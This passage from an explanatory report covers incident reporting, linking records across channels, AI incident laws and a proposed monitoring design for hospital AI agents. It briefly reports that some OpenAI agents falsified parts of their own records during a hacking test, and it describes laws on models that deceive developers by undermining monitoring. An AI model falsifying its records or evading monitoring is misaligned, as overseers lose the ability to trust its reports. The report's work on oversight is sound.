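| Neither | 826 | 22 | 3% |

The gap between 50% and 28% in the table could easily be due to chance because there were so few devices, and it did not hold after adjustment, so the table is only weak evidence that a device with problems in both channels is especially risky. Hazard ratios compare how soon and how often recalls happen in two groups. Compared with devices in neither channel, the ratio was 4.28 for devices with notices only and 2.77 for devices in both, with very wide plausible ranges of 1.01 to 13.10 and 0.87 to 14.28.

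The adjustment may also have removed some of the effect it was meant to measure. The model included the types of problem mentioned in the same reports and notices, and a device that appears in both channels will tend to have more types. So the lower ratio in this study leaves open whether the second channel adds anything.

It is also unclear whether the notices predict recalls or are simply part of them. A company that withdraws a faulty product in several countries may announce a recall in the United States and publish a notice in Europe on the same day, in which case both record one decision. Ren and colleagues counted notices and recalls up to the same final date without checking which came first, so some notices may have followed the recall. A fairer test would use only notices published before a recall, and check how often similar notices about other devices were not followed by one.

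Even then, the two channels would provide an incomplete warning, because 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither.

The study's finding about use-related problems also calls for some caution, because the counts for different types of problem are nearly equal and don't show what caused each recall. Of the recalled devices, 12 had at least one report or notice about how people used them, 11 had one about software and 10 had one about the device's output. A device could count towards all three, perhaps because of a joint failure, but the paper doesn't report how many did. The records are also linked by device rather than by event, so a software fault in Germany and a user's mistake in Ohio would appear as two problems with one product even if they were unrelated.

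### Coincidence, privacy and delay

Anyone who joins enough records will find some patterns that mean nothing. If a hospital tested 1,000 combinations of incident and injury at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would look connected by chance. The Dutch researchers limited this risk by choosing two combinations in advance, accidents with delirium, and clot prevention with clots. Having people read the cases also helps. The reviewers found no clinical connection in two-thirds of the admissions with both kinds of event. But reading cases takes time, and reviewers can be wrong about connections that medicine doesn't yet understand.

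Confounding, where a third factor makes two things occur together, is harder to deal with. In the Dutch hospital, frail patients probably had more incidents and more complications. The ransomware study handles this problem best because the attackers chose the date for reasons unrelated to the patients' health. Few technical faults are so independent of the patients they affect. An AI model, for example, is likely to make more mistakes on difficult scans, which come disproportionately from patients who would have done badly anyway.

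Privacy rules can prevent linkage. *Where Inequities Emerge*, a study of hospital patients in Kentucky, had to treat repeated stays by the same person as separate cases because the state's data contained no patient identifiers. Dameff and colleagues collected no identifiers either, so they couldn't follow individual patients from one organisation to the other. Joining records by hospital, as in the ransomware study, avoids some of this difficulty because the list of attacks needed no patient details. Researchers can also replace each patient's number with the same code in both databases. This hides names, but a joined record still reveals more about a person than either half did, and it might identify someone with a rare disease.

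Linking records has mostly been slow, and each new question still seems to need its own research project. The ransomware attacks took place from 2016 to 2021, and Levi (2023) reported the first estimate of deaths on public radio in October 2023. The journal version followed in 2026. In July 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) announced another project led by Neprash, on rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

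Some of this delay comes from peer review and getting access to data, and better systems could shorten it. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 24%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). A regulator with daily admission figures could notice that within days. But the extra deaths became visible only when the researchers combined data from dozens of attacks.

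Two records also can't be matched until the later one arrives. Patients at the Dutch hospital could complain up to two years after their stay. In the case of the missed tumour, the hospital could have joined the radiologist's approvals to the evening's alarms before she went home, and seen that she was approving scans too quickly, but it would have had to wait another five months to join them to the late diagnosis.

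## What happened when reports were pooled

Pooled reporting means collecting reports from several channels or organisations in one system. Hospitals, security agencies and aviation authorities have done this for years. If everyone reported to one permanent system, linking records might not need a new research project each time, but somebody would still have to match the reports.

### Ten years of reports from English hospitals

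In 2003 the National Health Service in England set up the National Reporting and Learning System and encouraged all staff to report incidents that had harmed patients or could have. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million reports that 148 hospital trusts sent over the following decade. The trusts sent about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, and nearly 1.1 million in the final year. Staff graded 70.3% of the incidents as harmless and 0.9% as causing severe harm or death.

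A pool this large can reveal a fault that is rare in any one place. If the same kind of pump fails once a year in each of 30 hospitals, each hospital sees one odd event, while the national office sees 30. The office issued national safety warnings based on the reports. But pooling helps by collecting many reports of the same kind of event, and the two halves of a joint failure usually look like different kinds of event.

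Other patterns in the pooled reports meant little without data on who was in hospital. Nearly two-thirds of admissions were of people over 65, so the fact that more than 60% of reports concerned this age group did not by itself suggest a problem with their care.

Regulators used the number of reports to judge how safe each hospital was. To test this approach, Howell and colleagues compared hospital trusts' reporting rates in 2011 with other measures. The typical trust sent 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation with patients' ratings of their care was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

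An earlier study by Hutchinson and colleagues had also found no link between reporting and outcomes, and attributed this to low reporting rates. That explanation became harder to defend once reports passed a million a year. Death rates are a crude measure of safety, though, because most people who die in hospital die of their illness. The result therefore shows that nobody should use the number of reports to rank hospitals, but reports may still be related to safety.

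Trusts where more staff said in the staff survey that they had seen an incident in the past month didn't send significantly more reports. Trusts that encouraged reporting did send more (a correlation of 0.26), and those that punished people involved in incidents sent fewer (−0.18). Both correlations are weak, and a survey can't prove that punishment caused the lower reporting. Still, a high count seems to reflect how staff expect managers to react at least as much as how often things go wrong.

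The paper also states that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but its tables show no significant link between claims and the overall number of reports. They also show that trusts with more claims per bed reported more harm.

Matching reports about the same person within the pool would have been hard because the researchers received the data without patients' identities. They would have had to rely on details such as age, sex and date. Age was missing from 37% of the reports, sex from 19% and the exact date from 15%. Between 29% and 63% of the reports had all three, depending on how the gaps overlapped.

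The size of the pool also becomes a problem here. A million reports make about 500 billion possible pairs. Comparing only reports from the same trust on the same day would leave about 9 million pairs, if the reports were spread evenly. Software could handle that many, but this restriction would miss the tumour in the earlier example, because the late diagnosis came five months after the approved scan.

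England has since replaced the system with Learn from Patient Safety Events, the service behind the national form described earlier. The form has a field for a supplier reference number, so if the vendor had opened a ticket under that number, somebody could match the two records directly. However, the person filling in the form would first have to suspect the software, and the radiologist had no reason to. Better forms also wouldn't make the number of reports a measure of safety, since a rise could still mean that staff had become more willing to report.

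### Many reports of the same attack

American companies have nearly the opposite problem, because they may have to report a cyberattack several times. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 federal reporting requirements in effect, or 52 including proposed ones, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The department looked at 22 agencies, whose deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days. Some communications companies had to report one incident twice to the same agency. Agencies also interpreted terms such as "substantial loss" and "serious impact" differently.

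Duplicates like these take up a company's time during a crisis without adding much information. If a company files four reports about one break-in, all four describe what that company saw. Anyone who added up the agencies' totals would count four attacks and still not know what the software's maker or another victim had noticed.

The department recommended a common definition, a standard deadline of 72 hours, a model form and more sharing between agencies. It also asked Congress to remove legal barriers to these changes. Progress has been slow, and *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a report by GAO, the US government's auditor, describes the department's continuing difficulties in harmonising the requirements and finding an efficient way for agencies to share reports.

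The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) should eventually bring many reports to one agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power or water, will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties had not begun by 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which had been under White House review since 1 October 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

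The new rule could become just one more requirement. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing duties.

In November 2026 CISA introduced a form on which organisations describe an attack in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The agency hopes this will help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. Shared terms could well show that two victims faced the same attacker, but they are less suited to failures without an attacker, such as an engineer's tool with too many permissions.

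In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single website to solve the problem of duplicate reports. A company would report an incident there once, and the system would pass the information to every authority entitled to it. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* lists the laws it would cover, which deal with cybersecurity, personal data, financial firms, critical services and digital identity. The AI Act isn't among them, though in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asks for it to be added.

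CENTR, which represents the registries that run national internet domains, objected that one EU-wide portal could make reporting less resilient and weaken operators' relationship with their national authorities. It also argued that the proposal mainly benefits a limited number of companies, mostly from outside the EU. The member states chose a different design in October 2026. Each country would have its own entry point, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Neither version exists yet, because negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

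Either version would save companies work, but neither would match reports by itself. To find a joint failure, someone has to compare reports from several organisations, whereas the Commission's plan sends one organisation's report to many authorities. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had each used such a portal in July 2026, it would have recorded two separate incidents until somebody noticed the same stolen credentials in both. With national portals, the two reports might have been held in different countries.

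### What AI laws require

Laws on AI incidents are newer and mostly cover severe harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table also shows who receives the reports and whether each duty applies at the end of 2026.

| Law | Events that companies must report | Recipient | Deadline | In force at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
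| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
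| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |

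Deception by a model counts in California only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, and materially increases catastrophic risk. It is the only one of the state's four categories that doesn't require that anyone was harmed. An earlier version of New York's act set much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

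The EU AI Act's main duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for one large group of high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the postponed rules include incident reporting, and gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into other products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

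At the end of 2026, these laws apply to the developers of the most advanced models, but to hardly any of the organisations that use those models. A hospital or a maker of scan-reading software may have duties under medical device rules, but those rules are a separate reporting channel. Since 2023, China has instead required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, and to tell the government about illegal content.

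The EU's definition covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, so a company couldn't easily avoid reporting a joint failure by pointing out that a person also made a mistake. But a regulator will learn of such a failure through this law only after someone has recognized that an AI system contributed to it.

### Would Meta or Amazon have had to report?

The bad advice from Meta's agent exposed company and user data to employees for almost two hours. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no one stole a model, so the event falls outside the definitions in California and New York. It might meet the EU's definition, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and letting employees see people's data without permission could breach a duty that protects it. That would depend on whose data it was and how well Meta had secured it, and the public accounts don't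 include those details.

Even then, the Act probably wouldn't have required a report. An agent that answers engineers' questions on an internal forum doesn't look like a high-risk system, and the duties for those systems hadn't taken effect. European data protection law may have been more likely to require one, since companies must report many leaks of personal data to a privacy regulator within 72 hours. But such a report could describe the exposure in full without mentioning that an AI agent had given the advice.

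Amazon's interruption would not have qualified under any of the three laws, whichever side is right about Kiro's part in it. Losing access to a page that tracks cloud spending, in one region for 13 hours, isn't a catastrophe, and the disruption wasn't irreversible because the service came back.

Both events come closer to meeting the definition of a cyber incident that DHS proposed in 2023. That definition includes access to the private information of a significant number of people, which might cover the Meta event, and disruption to a company's ability to deliver services, which might cover the Amazon event if a regulator read the definition broadly. A security agency could therefore learn of such events before an AI regulator did, and record them as access failures.

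It would be unreasonable to report every two-hour mistake to a government, because a regulator who received thousands of reports might overlook the few that mattered, as happens with alarms. But the same joint failure could easily do serious damage on another day, and the laws let companies keep quiet about it until it does.

The break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of that incident but may not require one next time. In California, whether a report was required might depend on the clause about deception. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as a test designed to provoke deception, and whether the behaviour raised catastrophic risk enough to require a report. In November, *The EU AI Act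 Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Why companies kept their incidents to themselves

Companies can share incident reports without being legally required to. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, began work in 2018 hoping that companies and governments would run their own collections and exchange data (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). Eight years later, this hasn't happened in the way he hoped.

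He blames the law more than indifference. Anyone who sues a company for damages has to prove harm, and the company's own record of an AI incident is a written account of harm that opposing lawyers can demand in court. A clearer explanation of what went wrong is more useful both to engineers and to the people suing. The legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

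McGregor says many companies collect related material, such as complaints and bug reports, without calling it a record of incidents or harm. This protects them but makes matching reports harder, because a "bug" in one company's files and an "injury" in a hospital's might be the same event.

His explanation is plausible and comes from years of dealing with these companies, but he doesn't test it against alternatives. Companies might also keep incidents private to protect trade secrets or their reputation, in which case a shield against lawsuits would change less than he hopes. The two explanations can be distinguished, because a company worried only about lawsuits should be willing to share once a law stops courts from using its reports.

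He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that don't add to the company's liability. This could help a company fix its own software, but it would do little for joint failures involving another organisation. A hospital, for example, would receive the new software without learning about the incident behind it.

He advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials already have routines for sharing those and companies object less. This makes sense as a political strategy, but it would leave out the missed tumour and probably most other cases in which nobody attacked anything. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, is broader. It would define terms from vulnerabilities to accidents and create a path towards federal reporting.

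The AI Incident Database does carry out one form of matching, in which editors link reports about the same event. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five per incident, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). But these are mostly news stories, which tend to describe the same visible part of an event several times.

### Lessons from nine industries

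*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the broadest comparison of pooled reporting. It covers nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare in the United States. It compares seven features of each industry's reporting systems: their purpose, who reports to whom, which kinds of incident count, whether harm must have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

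Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting system. Pilots and others can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Since 1975 the system has received more than two million reports, some with information that no other source had.

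The railways copied this design, and NASA runs their system too, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted operator and protection from punishment were evidently not enough. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI incidents also span many more industries than aviation incidents, and labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, are almost absent from AI companies.

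Collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, are the best example in the comparison of how reporting channels can add to each other. One study estimated that 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft reached the regulator's database. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

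To use those extra details, someone had to recognise that two reports concerned the same collision. This is probably easy when both give a flight and a time and describe a bird. Records of a joint failure seldom match this closely. The vendor's ticket about missed tumours and the hospital's complaint about false alarms describe different problems, so software that looks for duplicates would be unlikely to pair them.

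Another approach is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds and forwards them, so callers don't need to know which agency is responsible. It sends pollution reports to the environmental agency, for example, and train accident reports to the railway regulator. But sorting works best for incidents with one obvious type. If a failure involved both a software fault and a staffing problem, an office that forwarded each to a different regulator would separate the two reports again.

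Consumers also tend not to report problems to governments. In a European survey, 81% of those who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told an authority (some told more than one). With AI, people would probably complain first to the company or hospital whose service they use, so a government database would miss most of these complaints unless those organisations passed them on.

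### Learning, accountability or both

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies responsible for harm. To learn, an industry needs frank accounts of small mistakes, which people are less likely to give to an official who can fine them. Holding companies responsible requires names and compulsory reports. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose, as in aviation.

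The evidence that fear reduces reporting is fairly consistent. English hospitals that punished staff had slightly fewer reports, and studies in other industries found that some people worry about being identified even in anonymous systems. McGregor's account suggests that companies also report less when a report could end up in court.

Dixon and Frase looked at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend one national framework with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from other organisations and individuals, and reports from the public. All reports would include a standard set of information, and an independent board would investigate the most serious incidents.

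Some good evidence also supports compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints about identity theft by 10.1%. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data even when thieves had also stolen the key, and states that closed this loophole saw complaints about breaches fall by 13.1%. But when the rules on car defects were vague, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or gave the regulator misleading answers.

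The two proposals are closer than they appear. Dixon and Frase want one set of minimum requirements that different agencies can adapt, which doesn't have to mean a single database or set of penalties. The proposals still differ on whether reports made for learning should ever reach someone who can punish the reporter.

Lost reports are especially harmful for joint failures because both halves have to be on record. Suppose a vendor and a hospital each report their half 60% of the time when reporting is safe, and 40% of the time when a report could lead to a fine. If they decide independently, both halves are on record in 36% of joint failures in the first case and 16% in the second. A one-third drop in reports therefore cuts the number of complete pairs by more than half.

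Keeping learning and punishment apart would preserve the 36% of cases in which both halves are reported, but if the vendor and the hospital report to different systems that never exchange data, nobody would connect the two reports. If the operators could match 80% of these pairs, they would find about 29% of all joint failures, compared with at most 16% under a single punitive system. But if a legal duty raised each side's reporting rate to 70%, both halves would be on record in 49% of cases.

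Which of these is more realistic probably depends on who is reporting. A company can be fined for staying silent, and regulators can sometimes discover serious harm in other ways, so a duty to report it may well work. A tired radiologist who approves a scan too quickly, and later realises that no one was hurt, risks little by keeping quiet and a lot by reporting the mistake in a punitive system. It therefore seems sensible to require companies to report serious harm and to protect individuals who report near misses, provided somebody can match the two sets of records.

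That protection can make reports harder to match. Removing a reporter's name, workplace and shift makes it safer for her to be frank, but those details would connect her report to the vendor's log. A body that reporters trust with their names could match the reports first and remove the names afterwards. Fully anonymous reports rule this out and leave investigators with no one to call when a second report arrives months later.

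## How the records of AI agents could be joined

An organisation that uses an AI agent could connect its own records without waiting for a research project or a regulator. It could use cross-channel monitoring, continuously matching technical, human and outcome records so that a joint failure shows up as one event. No published trial has tested such a system as a whole. The design below is a proposal based on evidence about its parts, and some of those parts are also untested.

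For example, the hospital's booking agent read a scan result wrongly marked "clear" and proposed cancelling the patient's next appointment, and a clerk clicked to confirm.

### Three streams of records

The technical stream covers what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need, including the instructions and outside information that reached the model, its written reasoning, its replies and actions, the versions of the model and the surrounding software, and the errors that its tools returned.

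They group the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In the booking office, a system factor might be a standing instruction to free up appointments that nobody needs. The wrong scan result would be a contextual factor. If the agent took "clear" to mean that the patient needed no follow-up of any kind, that would be a cognitive error. The term describes the agent's behaviour without assuming that it thinks like a person. Each explanation needs different evidence. The change log would show whether the instruction was new, and the input would contain the wrong result. The model's written reasoning might show how it got from "clear" to a cancellation, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

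For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues asked 23 experts what to record when somebody attacks an agent, and much of their list would also help after an accident. They would log changes to the agent's memory, the tools it used and those it could have used, and how much freedom it had both on paper and in practice. Recording both kinds of freedom matters if the hospital's policy requires a clerk to approve every cancellation but someone has switched on automatic approval. They also warn against logs that are too literal. An entry recording a click on a certain part of the screen is of little use unless it also records that the approve button was there.

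None of the three groups of causes covers the person who approves the action, so the hospital also needs a stream of records about that person. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how many they approve in an hour, how long requests wait, and how often reviewers overrule the agent or ask someone senior. The radiologist's record should also include how many alarms she had already dismissed that evening.

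Approval time is a crude measure of care. An experienced clerk may need only three seconds to review an obvious request, while a distracted one may leave a request open for a minute during a phone call. It makes more sense to compare each approval time with those for similar requests. An unusually fast approval is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove carelessness.

The outcome stream contains complaints, injuries, financial losses and reversals, in which somebody undoes what the agent did. Reversals are especially useful because they happen during ordinary work. If a nurse notices that the agent cancelled an appointment and rebooks it, the booking system can log a possible near miss without anyone filling in a form. Some reversals won't indicate an error by the agent, since patients also change their minds.

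| Stream | What it records | What might raise a flag | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Actions, tool calls, errors, versions, inputs | A second model disagrees with the output, or a tool returns an error | Seconds to hours |
| Human | Approval times, overrides, alarms already handled, requests waiting | An approval much faster than usual for that kind of request | Seconds to hours |
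| Outcome | Complaints, reversals, injuries, losses | Any of these that concerns something the agent did | Hours to years |

### One number to follow an action

Joining the streams requires a shared action identifier, a number that appears in every record of an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a record with such identifiers, for agents that delegate tasks to each other. It has one number for the whole workflow, another for the current task and a third for the task that led to it. It also lists the requesting agent, the agent that carried out the request, the time, the outcome and any error code.

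In the hospital, the workflow number would be assigned at the scan. The records of the model's result, the radiologist's approval, the agent's proposal, the clerk's click and the cancellation would all include that number, and each would also link to the record of the previous step. Someone could then trace the cancelled appointment back to the misread scan.

For this to work, the booking system must store the number with the appointment. A patient can then complain about her cancelled appointment without knowing that an agent was involved, and whoever opens the entry will find the number. Ezell and colleagues describe something similar at OpenAI, where users who report a problem can include a conversation ID that lets the company find its logs. That relies on users to supply the ID, but a hospital could supply it for the patient.

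The agent also needs its own identity. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a separate ID, linked to a named person responsible for it, and advise against letting agents use an employee's login. If the booking agent used the clerk's login, the hospital's records would show that she had cancelled the appointment herself, and the technical half of the failure would be missing from them.

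Matching records by time alone would be much less reliable. Clocks in different systems can disagree, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, and a busy clerk may confirm several requests in the same minute.

### When two records become a case

Software can compare the technical and human records within minutes, or at the latest by the end of the shift. Outcomes need a longer window, which should depend on the action. A week may be enough for a deleted file, because someone will soon miss it. For scans, two years would be more sensible, since the tumour was discovered after five months and a complaint could easily take several more.

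Many logs won't last that long. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that developed gradually. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. They suggest a default period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation or the agent does risky work. A hospital could also keep a short entry for every action for the full two years, recording the action's number, time, software version and any flags. After the full log was deleted, the short entry might still show that a failure was joint, though probably not why it happened.

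The matching rule could be fairly simple:

- A technical flag and a human flag with the same action number open a case.
- A complaint, injury, loss or reversal that concerns something the agent did opens a case alone.
- If a number is missing, software suggests matches based on the patient, the time and the type of action, and a person confirms or rejects them.
- A technical or human flag alone only adds to the totals, but somebody reads a random sample of these.

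*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of agent failures, already uses a similar mixture of exact and approximate matching. It collected 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source and linked those that shared an identifier, a source or quotation, or a vendor and date, or that had similar titles. A curator checked every proposed link, and removing the 115 duplicates left 487 records.

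The registry's labels would not suit the hospital, because each record has exactly one causal role. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, a human acted on its output in 36, and the other 71 fall into two other classes. A cancellation that an agent proposed and a clerk approved could fit both of the first two classes. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 of the roles as debatable, and some of those events may well belong in two classes. The two yes-or-no questions suggested earlier for incident forms would work better.

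### Who reads the cases, and who can stop the agent

Sebin and Karaman Sebin assign people and responses to each of the five stages through which a weakness in an AI system can lead to harm. Their template also includes a schedule for checking each stage and the conditions for stepping in.

| Stage | What to watch | Who is responsible | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in data or design | Missing data, disputed labels, under-represented groups | Developer or data manager, with a clinical lead | Hold the launch, fix the data, test again |
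| Bad output | Local error rates, errors by patient group, unfamiliar inputs | The model's owner and the hospital | Restrict use, return to an older version, suspend |
| Human response | Agreement with wrong advice, overrides, checking time, number of alerts | Whoever runs the workflow, with clinical and human-factors staff | Redesign the work, change the alerts, test again |
| Changed decision | Tests, referrals, waiting times, workload | The clinical service, operations and safety staff | Adjust thresholds, add staff, narrow the use |
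| Injury | Harm and near misses per use, severity, repeats | Safety or AI governance team, system owner, developer | Contain, investigate, report, correct or withdraw |

The template's great merit is that it assigns every warning sign to someone. But the model's owner and the workflow's owner could each find their own figures acceptable while both kinds of failure kept affecting the same patients. The hospital therefore needs someone responsible for cases where both failures occur. Sebin and Karaman Sebin leave the thresholds to each hospital and say that nobody has yet validated the template in a prospective study.

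Two people should read each case, one who understands the software and one who knows the work. In the Swedish study of software incidents, staff and manufacturers often named different causes, so either reader alone might miss one of the causes. Together they would establish whether the output was wrong, whether the check failed, whether either failure alone would have caused harm, and which came first.

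The report template in Sidhu and colleagues suits this task fairly well. The reporter can tick several suspected causes, including problems with the model, user behaviour and the organisation, and marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Initial, follow-up and final reports share one incident number, so a misread scan can be added later to a case that was first reported as a cancelled appointment. But the template has no questions about how long the approval took or how many alarms the reviewer had handled, so the hospital would have to add them.

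Whoever reads the cases also needs the power to act. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to pause a workflow, take away the agent's tools, undo actions that haven't yet taken effect, or go back to manual work. In the hospital, the clerk could pause the agent in her own office, and the reviewer on duty could suspend it everywhere. Restarting it should require approval from both the clinical lead and the system's owner, because the person under most pressure to clear the backlog shouldn't decide alone. The shutdown also has to stop any other agents the first one started, which might otherwise carry on.

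While the agent is stopped, someone has to book every appointment by hand. Some matches will also be false, so stopping the agent automatically after every match would be excessive. A delay may work better. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for deals between companies' agents, and the hospital could similarly hold a cancelled slot for a day before giving it to somebody else. The software would then have time to compare the records while the mistake was still easy to undo.

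### What matching could find

In the made-up example used earlier, 10,000 of 1,000,000 outputs were wrong, 50,000 got a careless review, and 2,000 had both failures. Someone looking for those 2,000 in two unconnected lists would have to read 58,000 outputs (10,000 + 50,000 − 2,000). If the records were joined, with perfect detection and matching, they would have to read only the 2,000. They could also find them by reading just the 10,000 wrong outputs if each entry showed how its review had gone, but then somebody would already have joined the records.

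Real detectors miss things. Suppose the technical stream flags 70% of wrong outputs, the human stream flags 60% of careless reviews, and each stream lacks the action number for 10% of its records. If all these gaps are independent, the share of joint failures that the system finds is:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 34%

That is about 680 of the 2,000 if the gaps are independent, but they may not be. With the same totals, the system would find up to 1,080 joint failures if the two streams tended to miss the same cases, and as few as 340 if they tended to miss different ones. Filling in all the missing numbers would raise the 680 to 840 without improving the detectors, and might well be the easiest step available.

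False flags increase the number of outputs to review. If the technical stream wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs and the human stream wrongly flags 5% of careful reviews, together they will flag about 92,500 outputs. Only about 1,520 of these will have two flags with matching numbers, and 680 of those will be genuine joint failures. That is a little under half, a far higher share than in either list alone. Another 1,320 joint failures will be missed because they don't have a matching pair of flags.

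Outcome reports can recover some of those. Suppose a quarter of the harmed patients complain or return with an illness that somebody reports, and staff can trace each report by hand. That would reveal another 330 joint failures, for a total of 1,010. If the system instead opened a case only when all three streams agreed, and outcome reports also lacked 10% of their numbers, it would find only about 150.

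An outcome report must therefore be enough to open a case on its own. Microsoft's experience with its generative AI services also supports this, since many of the incident reports came from people.

This rule creates a lot of work. The earlier example assumed that 20,000 patients per million would have had a late diagnosis anyway. If a quarter of them also reported it, staff would have 5,500 outcome reports to check, and only 500 would concern joint failures, including 170 that the flags had already revealed. Most checks could be short, because a second radiologist could look at the old scan first and close the case if no tumour was visible. Spread over 50 hospitals with 20,000 scans each, the work comes to about 110 outcome reports and 30 matched cases per hospital per year.

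### Privacy and the monitoring of staff

To protect patients' privacy, Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only the data that monitoring needs, replacing names with codes, and documenting where the data goes and when it is deleted. They admit that this conflicts with their advice to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident, and that attackers can sometimes work out which person a code refers to.

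A hospital could reduce the conflict with patient privacy by matching only the action numbers and flags, which contain no medical details. Reviewers would open a patient's file only when there was a case to review. Some risk would remain, but reviewers would open far fewer files, and far fewer people would see them.

Reports that leave the hospital need stricter limits. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation keeps from what it discloses, and suggest that standardised reports use broad categories instead of free text. That protects patients and trade secrets, but people often need a narrative to understand a joint failure. It would be better to publish the categories and let investigators see the full account.

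Because the human stream times every approval, clerks may reasonably fear that managers will use the figures to rank or discipline them. Some would probably learn to leave each request open for ten seconds before clicking, which would spoil the data without improving the checking. Fear could also make staff slower to report complaints or reverse an agent's action, both of which the design needs them to do.

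A European aviation regulation cited by Pustozerova and colleagues offers a partial answer. It combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, avoids punishing reporters, and removes identifying details. The hospital could likewise give managers figures only for whole teams and shifts, and let case reviewers see one person's approval times only for the action under review. It should agree with staff in advance that nobody will use these times to discipline them, except perhaps in cases of deliberate harm. This promise is easy to break, so an outside body or a union may have to hold the key that links codes to names.

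The data could also help the staff. If the records showed that one radiologist had handled dozens of false alarms alone, they would support her case for a second person on the evening shift.

### A new source of alarm fatigue

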